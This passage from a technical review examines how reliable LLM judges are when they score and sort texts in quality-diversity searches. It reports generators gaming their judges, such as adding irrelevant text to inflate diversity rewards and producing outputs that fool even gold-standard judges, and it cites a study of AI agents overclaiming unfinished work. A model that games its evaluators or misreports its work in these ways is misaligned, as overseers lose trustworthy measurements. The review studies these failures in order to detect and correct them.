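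The team again suspected reward hacking, but the unseeded runs also started worse, with early texts that contained stray titles, web addresses and phrases copied from the prompt. Some of these became rarer as the search went on, while others survived because the judge didn't penalise them enough. The search therefore failed to remove some existing flaws, which is different from introducing new ones. The fall in label agreement is also weak evidence of a worse judge, because agreement between the two raters fell by almost as much. The opinion runs that changed one example at a time did better without seeds, with a human QD score of 0.833 compared with 0.739 for the seeded runs.

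The study's clearest sign of reward hacking came from runs guided by embeddings rather than a judge. In those runs, the highest-scoring texts ended up echoing the sentence that defined quality.

The team also tried other ways of sorting the stories about a spy and a politician, running each once. When the axis ran from "hero spy" to "hero politician", the search filled all 20 bins and had a QD score of 19.6 out of 20. But some stories left out whichever character was not the hero, although the quality prompt asked for both. The descriptor may have been correct for those stories, but the quality judge wrongly gave them high scores. An opinion search could similarly fill every stance cell with answers that state a position clearly but give no reasons for it.

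An axis from historical to science fiction is closer to a descriptor failure. The search filled 19 of the 20 bins, but some stories at the historical end had no clear historical setting. One, about a spy and a politician trading coded messages, could take place in almost any period. The judge had only two labels, so a story with no trace of science fiction could count as historical, just as a neutral opinion could count as positive.

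Most of this evidence concerns the quality judge. Few studies directly measure whether a generator exploits a stance descriptor, and neither the QDAIF study nor the later work on diversity rewards does.

### Rewarding variety during training

In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained on maths problems and rewarded for diverse responses gave a correct answer and then added irrelevant text, which raised its measured diversity. Giving less credit to responses unrelated to the question didn't solve the problem, because the model then added superficially related text. The problem didn't appear when a reward model scored the whole response instead of just the final answer.

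A diversity measure based on shared word sequences had a similar weakness in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025). In maths training, models raised their diversity scores with changes unrelated to solving the problem, and they solved fewer problems than models trained without a diversity reward. On general prompts, measuring diversity with a classifier that grouped responses by meaning produced more real variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* gives no diversity reward to responses below a quality threshold and penalises excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. An archive could use a minimum quality score too, but that wouldn't stop a good answer from going into the wrong cell.

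Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's study of short stories is closer to an archive, because a judge's labels for genre, tone and style supplied part of the reward. The researchers also tried embedding distance as the diversity reward, starting from the same model.

| Diversity reward | Tone coverage | Style coverage | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet (starting model) | 0.717 | 0.684 | 0.174 |
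| Embedding distance | 0.616 | 0.539 | 0.230 |
| Judge's labels | 0.832 | 0.801 | 0.226 |

Rewarding embedding distance increased that distance but reduced the variety of tone and style. The high coverage in the last row is less informative, because coverage uses the same categories as the reward and would also rise if the model had learned to trigger different labels with superficial changes. Embedding distance is better evidence, because it rose even when only the judge's labels were rewarded. People also found the stories from this training more varied than those from two other methods. So the judge's labels led to at least some real variety, although the study doesn't report whether the judge mislabelled stories more often as training went on.

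*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* is the nearest case to stance. Its reward used embeddings to count how many reference perspectives a response covered. Many references shared words with the question or used the same moral phrases, so one generated perspective could match several of them. The researchers masked common words from the question and allowed each perspective only one match. They then tested the trained models with a different method, which checks whether one text logically supports another. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 46.7, compared with 27.2 when it was only prompted to give several perspectives, so the gain wasn't limited to the measure used in training. The paper didn't test whether a generator would learn to exploit the flaw in the matching method.

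### Whether a more accurate judge gives better results

In their September 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues also used judges to provide rewards. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, and one of two judges checked each response against a list of criteria. The judge either answered true or false for each criterion or gave a rating from 0 to 10.

Ratings led to better final models in 10 of 16 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, 10 or more wins would happen by chance about 23% of the time. With the stronger judge, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, even though they made its verdicts less accurate in all four settings tested. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties, and responses that all get the same score provide no training signal.

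Accuracy and results moved together in other comparisons, so the study doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation generally improved both, and checking all the criteria in one call generally made both worse. The study has no human labels. Three models supplied the reference verdicts, and one of them also graded the final responses, so the measures of accuracy and results could share errors.

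Fewer ties could also help with an archive's quality scores, because a new answer must score higher than the elite to replace it. They don't help with stance labels, since the judge only needs to choose the right cell.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a larger mismatch between how judges performed on a fixed test and how well they worked in training. They trained judges to imitate a stronger model, which they treated as the gold standard. Judges that reasoned before scoring were only slightly better on the test than judges that didn't, but the difference in training was large. When a generator was trained with judges that didn't reason, its reward kept rising while its score from the gold-standard judge fell. With reasoning judges, its gold-standard score also became high.

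But the high scores came from outputs that misled the gold-standard judge too. They also misled GPT-4.1, which judges a public benchmark. It preferred an 8-billion-parameter model's outputs to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. Judges can share weaknesses, so agreement from a judge that played no part in training is not enough to show that high scores are deserved.

### Tracking agreement during the search

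Researchers can check whether a search is exploiting its judge by comparing the judge's labels with those of people and of a held-out judge, a second model that has no influence on the search. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* offers a template from maths training. Every ten steps, the generator answered 100 test problems twice, and the researchers counted the wrong answers that the judge accepted. They measured the increase in this count from the start, so errors the judge already made didn't count as exploitation.

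The baseline for a judge's agreement with people should come from answers that nobody used to adjust the judge's prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with people on 80% of the small sample used to tune it but only 51.9% of the full set. That drop happened without any search for high-scoring texts, but researchers who took 80% as the baseline could easily mistake it for exploitation of the judge.

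When a search keeps an archive, researchers should sample both the elites and the new answers, including those the search discards. The table shows how often the search's judge might agree with people in three made-up searches.

| What the search does | New answers, early | New answers, late | Elites, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds no error | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Keeps errors | 95% | 95% | 75% |
| Keeps errors and produces more of them | 95% | 70% | 60% |

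Agreement on new answers falls only in the last search. Late answers may be harder to label, so researchers should also track agreement between people. A control run that picks parents at random from all earlier answers would show whether agreement falls even when the judge doesn't influence selection.

As in an audit, each cell needs its own agreement figure. With five cells, four stages of the search and 50 new answers from each cell at each stage, people would have to label 1,000 answers. At 90% agreement, each figure would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 95% to 70% but not one from 95% to 90%.

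The held-out judge can label every answer at little cost and show where the two judges increasingly disagree. It should come from a different company, and researchers shouldn't use its labels to change the prompt or decide when to stop, because it would then influence the search too. People should read some answers on which the judges disagree and some on which they agree.

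## Repeated judging, panels and statistical correction

Calling a judge repeatedly reduces only its random errors, and other models may share its systematic errors. Human labels can correct for both types of error, but mainly in totals rather than individual answers.

### How many calls a stable label needs

Suppose a judge mislabels moderate answers about car-free streets as "strongly for" 5% of the time, independently on every call. A majority of three calls is wrong only if at least two of them are:

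3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

That is a large improvement for a single answer. But with 300 moderate answers next to an empty cell, the false-filling formula still gives an 89% chance that at least one is wrongly placed in that cell.

| Calls per answer | Wrong majority | Empty cell falsely filled | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | over 99.9% | 300 |
| 3 | 0.7% | 89% | 900 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 29% | 1,500 |
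| 7 | 0.02% | 6% | 2,100 |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1% | 2,700 |

Repeating the call only when an answer is about to fill an empty cell, and requiring three identical labels, would take fewer calls. About 15 of the 300 answers would reach this check, so it would need about 30 extra calls. It would reduce the risk of false filling to about 4%. However, a truly strong answer, which the judge recognises 95% of the time, would pass all three calls only 86% of the time.

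These figures assume the judge is equally likely to mislabel every answer. Suppose instead that it never mislabels 270 of the answers and mislabels the other 30 half the time. The average error rate is still 5%, but a majority vote on each of those 30 is wrong half the time, however many calls it includes. Requiring three identical labels would still fill the cell falsely 98% of the time.

Real judges are more consistent on some questions than on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Abel Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of two good responses 50 times for each of 29 questions. A single call matched the majority of the 50 calls 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three calls, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 14 easier questions, three calls were enough for 95%. On the 15 harder ones, 15 calls reached only 90%, and 50 did not reach 95%.

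A stable verdict can still depend on the judge and the prompt. Even after 50 calls each, the two models preferred the same response on only 22 of the 29 questions. Rewording the prompt changed the majority's choice in 5 of 20 cases. The order of the responses also varied between calls, so position bias caused some of the instability.

Newer judges often need fewer repeats. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged eight times whether each of 774 reports by AI agents admitted that work was unfinished. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether a report was misleading or made an explicit false claim. A stance judge might similarly give different answers when choosing between "for" and "strongly for".

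Voting over repeated calls corrects few errors when the judge makes the same errors each time. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how strongly errors on repeated calls were correlated. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that the judge fails on the same items every time. On a test of choosing between two responses, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for four Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

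To predict such results, they give each text its own chance of a correct label, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters ps and (1 − p)s, where p is the judge's average accuracy and s = 1/ρ − 1. For a judge with 95% accuracy and ρ = 0.7, this model predicts that a majority vote of three calls is wrong 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% if the calls' errors were independent. Two extra calls per answer would therefore barely improve on the 5% error rate of a single call.

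Varying the wording can expose errors that exact repeats miss. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), the decision model JEV changed none of its verdicts over 96 repeated requests but changed 4 of 48 when the instructions were paraphrased. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds that a judge can become more stable under repetition but less stable under rewording. It recommends using a small set of test calls to decide whether voting is worthwhile. On 120 new items, the strategy chosen this way beat the alternative.

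### Search algorithms that question their own archives

A search can give more judge calls to the answers that matter most. Flageat and Cully describe several versions of MAP-Elites that either do this or avoid repeated evaluation.

| Method | What it evaluates again | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites-sampling | every new solution, a fixed number of times | wastes calls on poor solutions |
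| Adaptive-sampling | promising new solutions and the elites they challenge | has to work through solutions one at a time |
| Archive-sampling | everything in the archive, once per round | a newcomer evaluated once can displace a well-tested solution |
| Deep-Grid | nothing | can replace a good solution with a worse one |

MAP-Elites-sampling evaluates each solution several times and averages the scores and descriptors before placing it in a cell. Adaptive-sampling evaluates a new solution as many times as the elite in its cell has been evaluated, but drops it early if it seems weak. It also evaluates the elite once more each time a new solution challenges it. If the elite seems to belong in another cell, the algorithm moves it, and if the elite lands outside its main cell too often, the algorithm discards it. Each cell holds several solutions so that another can replace the elite.

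In each round, Archive-sampling empties the archive, evaluates every stored solution once more and puts it back according to the running average of its evaluations. It also keeps some solutions in reserve. A variant, Parallel-Adaptive-sampling, also evaluates new solutions several times, which makes the comparison with stored solutions fairer.

Deep-Grid relies on similar solutions instead of repeated evaluations. Each cell holds many solutions. Deep-Grid adds every new solution to its cell, and any solution already there can be replaced. Higher-scoring solutions in the cell are more likely to become parents. If a solution reached the cell by luck, its offspring will mostly land in other cells, so over time the cell fills with solutions whose offspring return to it.

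Flageat and Cully compared these methods on a robot arm and three simulated walking robots, giving each method the same number of evaluations per round. They tested the parallel variant of Adaptive-sampling instead of the original. Deep-Grid did best on three tasks, judged by corrected QD score and running time. On the hardest task, a four-legged robot called Ant, Archive-sampling and its variant were clearly better.

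MAP-Elites-sampling did surprisingly badly, and with the smallest budget it did worse than ordinary MAP-Elites. One reason is that it evaluates each solution eight times, so a budget of 1,024 evaluations covers only 128 new solutions. Flageat and Cully also suspect that it rejected unreliable early solutions that could have led to better ones. They conclude that it is more promising to admit varied solutions and check them later.

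None of these tasks involved language, and Deep-Grid's assumption is doubtful for text. A small change to a robot's controller usually changes its movement a little, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its stance. Archive-sampling seems easier to apply to text. An archive with nine cells and five answers per cell would need only 45 extra judgements per round. The reserves would also preserve answers that belong in a cell when a misclassified answer has beaten them.

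The 2023 follow-up by Grillotti and colleagues changes the solutions themselves so that they land in the right cell more reliably. Their method, ARIA, starts from a finished archive and works in two phases:

1. **Improve.** It evaluates each solution repeatedly, finds the cell that contains its average descriptor, and makes that cell the target. It then tries many slightly altered versions and moves the solution towards those that do best.
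2. **Complete.** It takes a solution next to an empty cell, makes the empty cell the new target, and repeats the process until it has tried every cell.

An altered version with quality f and descriptor d gets the score

f, if d is in the target cell

f_min − ‖d − c‖, if it is not

where c is the centre of the cell and f_min is the lowest possible quality. Any version inside the cell therefore beats any version outside it. On an arm task and two simulated robots, the best versions of ARIA had a QD score 30% higher than the standard methods and improved reproducibility by at least 20%.

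A text version could rewrite "Yes, but let disabled residents drive to their doors" until the judge labelled it "for" every time. That might make an unclear answer clearer, or it might just remove the condition. The completion phase is riskier, because it would keep rewriting a moderate answer until the judge accepted it as a strong one. If the judge regularly misreads some phrase, this rewriting is an efficient way to find it, and the judge would then make the same error every time.

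### Why nine judges can count as two

A panel of different models can outvote an error that only one of them makes, so its value depends on how often the models make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is a different task from classifying stance. Each of the 1,000 items in the main test had labels from 100 people, and the most common label served as the reference.

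The effective number of independent judges is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between the errors of each pair. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The published figures imply that all nine chose the same wrong label on about 29 of the 51. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94% as a panel.

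Some of these shared errors were on items where people disagreed, because Kohli deliberately included many such items. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the effective number was only 2.67. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective number to 1.94. Excluding one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy estimated for independent judges.

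The exact number won't apply to stance, but the three labels are similar to "for", "against" and "neutral". On the items that every judge got wrong, more than half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", which resembles stance judges' tendency to find a position where people find none. If a panel of stance judges agreed on the same wrong label as often as this one did, it would unanimously mislabel about nine of 300 answers.

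Newer judges share errors too. Rao and Callison-Burch tested other models on 84 errors that JEV had made with confidence. GPT-6 Luna and a DeepSeek model each repeated 81 of them, and a Gemini model repeated 80. Even a unanimous panel is therefore weak evidence that a label is right, although some of these errors may be on texts where the human raters disagreed.

### Correcting totals with human labels

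If people label a sample, researchers can estimate how often the judge makes each kind of error and correct its totals. Take a log of 1,000 answers and a judge that treats them like this:

| Judge's label | Truly for | Truly neutral | Truly against |
|---|---|---|---|
| for | 90% | 20% | 0% |
| neutral | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| against | 0% | 10% | 90% |

This table is a confusion matrix, C. If p is the list of true shares and q is the list of shares the judge reports, then q = Cp, so p = C⁻¹q.

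| | For | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's count | 370 | 400 | 230 |
| Corrected count | 300 | 500 | 200 |

Applying the judge's labelling rates to the corrected counts reproduces the judge's own counts. For example, if the judge labels 90% of the 300 answers that are really "for" and 20% of the 500 neutral ones as "for", the total is 370. About 100 of those 370 answers are really neutral, but the calculation doesn't identify which ones. The elite's chance of being misfiled isn't necessarily 27% (100 out of 370), because it also depends on the answers' quality scores.

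With only two labels, the correction is

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real members the judge recognises, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of other answers it wrongly includes. *AuAu* (2026) uses this formula to estimate how often language models' open answers are authoritarian. It also resamples the human-labelled texts, so that the margin of error reflects uncertainty about the judge.

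That uncertainty makes the correction unhelpful for rare cells. Suppose the judge labels 10 of 1,000 answers "strongly for". It recognises 90% of such answers, and in a check of 200 answers that were not strongly for, it wrongly gave 2 that label. Using the observed false-positive rate of 1% gives a corrected share of zero. But 2 errors in 200 are compatible with a true false-positive rate from 0.1% to 3.6%, so the log could contain no strongly supportive answers or about ten. Reading the ten labelled answers would show whether the judge was right about them, and it takes a few minutes.

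*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that false positives cause most of the bias for rare categories, and that estimating the false-positive rate takes many human-checked negatives. With ten values, the matrix has 100 entries to estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) suggests merging rare categories or assuming that errors occur only between neighbours. Merging "strongly for" with "for" would make the estimate more stable, but the matrix would no longer show how often the judge confuses the two.

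Correction works better for comparing collections. If a judge has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, it shrinks a true difference of 10 percentage points between two archives to 6 points. Dividing the measured difference by 0.8 − 0.2 restores the true one. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) tests corrections of this kind on value labels for news articles and party manifestos. The division assumes that the judge has the same error rates in both archives, which is doubtful if the search behind one of them has learned to exploit the judge. The human-labeled sample used to estimate those rates should therefore come from the archives themselves.

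When there are few human labels, limits on the judge's error rates can make the estimate steadier. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, first use the human labels to set a plausible range for each rate. If a judge recognised 18 of 20 real members, for example, the range for its TPR would be about 78% to 94%. The software then finds the share, and the error rates within those ranges, that best fit all the human and judge labels.

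In tests on toxic comments and unsafe responses, the method lowered mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Fitting the model separately for different levels of judge confidence lowered the error by up to about 30%. The method handles only two labels, and a wrong limit introduces a bias that more data won't remove. For a category that makes up 1% of texts, a small mistake in the assumed false positive rate causes about 99 times as much bias as an equal mistake in the true positive rate.

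### When a different judge changes the conclusion

The choice of judge and prompt can decide whether a study finds a difference. For *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 13 million annotations from 18 models on 37 tasks, including stance and ideology classification. They tested 2,361 hypotheses using human labels and again using each model's labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos.

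Their risk measure is the average of how often the model's labels show a difference that the human labels don't, and how often they miss or reverse a difference that the human labels do show. The risk was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. It was as low as 5% for humour detection but exceeded 65% for ideology and frame classification in some configurations. For comparison, drawing conclusions at random had a risk of about 62%.

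One configuration with an F1 score of 93 out of 100 still had a risk of 50%, so high accuracy didn't guarantee safety. Baumann and colleagues also found that for 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Part of the risk comes from the method, because a result near the significance threshold can change when only a few labels change. The models are also from 2025 or earlier. But someone who compares archives under several judges and reports only the most favourable result could mislead readers in the same way, so researchers should choose the judge and prompt before they see the results.

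With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%. Mixing human and model labels without correction raised it to 30–38%. Two statistical corrections brought the rate down to about the level of human labels alone, but they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture did.

### Letting the judge abstain

A correction can't identify the misfiled answers, but a risk score can suggest which ones a person should read. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, calculate such a score without human labels. It combines three signals about a panel's verdict: how undecided the panel is (U), how poorly each judge's confidence matches a prediction based on the other judges (C), and how much the verdict depends on the order of the options or the instructions (S). Each signal is converted into a percentile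 z between 0 and 1, and then

risk = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3)

A single very high percentile raises the risk sharply. In one example, every judge on the panel agreed on a wrong verdict, but the verdict depended so heavily on the order of the responses that its risk was 0.967.

Across five benchmarks and five ways of combining votes, accepting only the safest 80% of verdicts raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and accepting only the safest half raised it by 12.2 points. The score was also better than the alternatives at finding errors that at least 80% of the judges agreed on. None of the benchmarks measured stance. Even on the benchmark with the best result, about 6% of the verdicts in the safest half were wrong.

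A simpler rule is to accept a label when the judge is confident and ask a person otherwise, but how well this works depends on the judge. When *JEV-as-a-Judge* reversed the order of two responses, all 23 of GPT-6's changed verdicts had a confidence below 0.9. The confidence was 0.9 or higher for 70% of Qwen3.5's changed verdicts and 52% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted most of these two judges' changed verdicts without human review.

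When the judge abstains, the answer should go to a person so that hedged opinions are not lost. The reading need not take long if each cell keeps its reserve answers. Suppose a "strongly for" cell contains 10 correctly classified answers and 15 misclassified ones, with similar quality scores. A person who reads from the highest score down will need to read two or three answers on average to find one that belongs. If the cell contains only the 15 misclassified answers, reading them all will show that the judge filled it by mistake.
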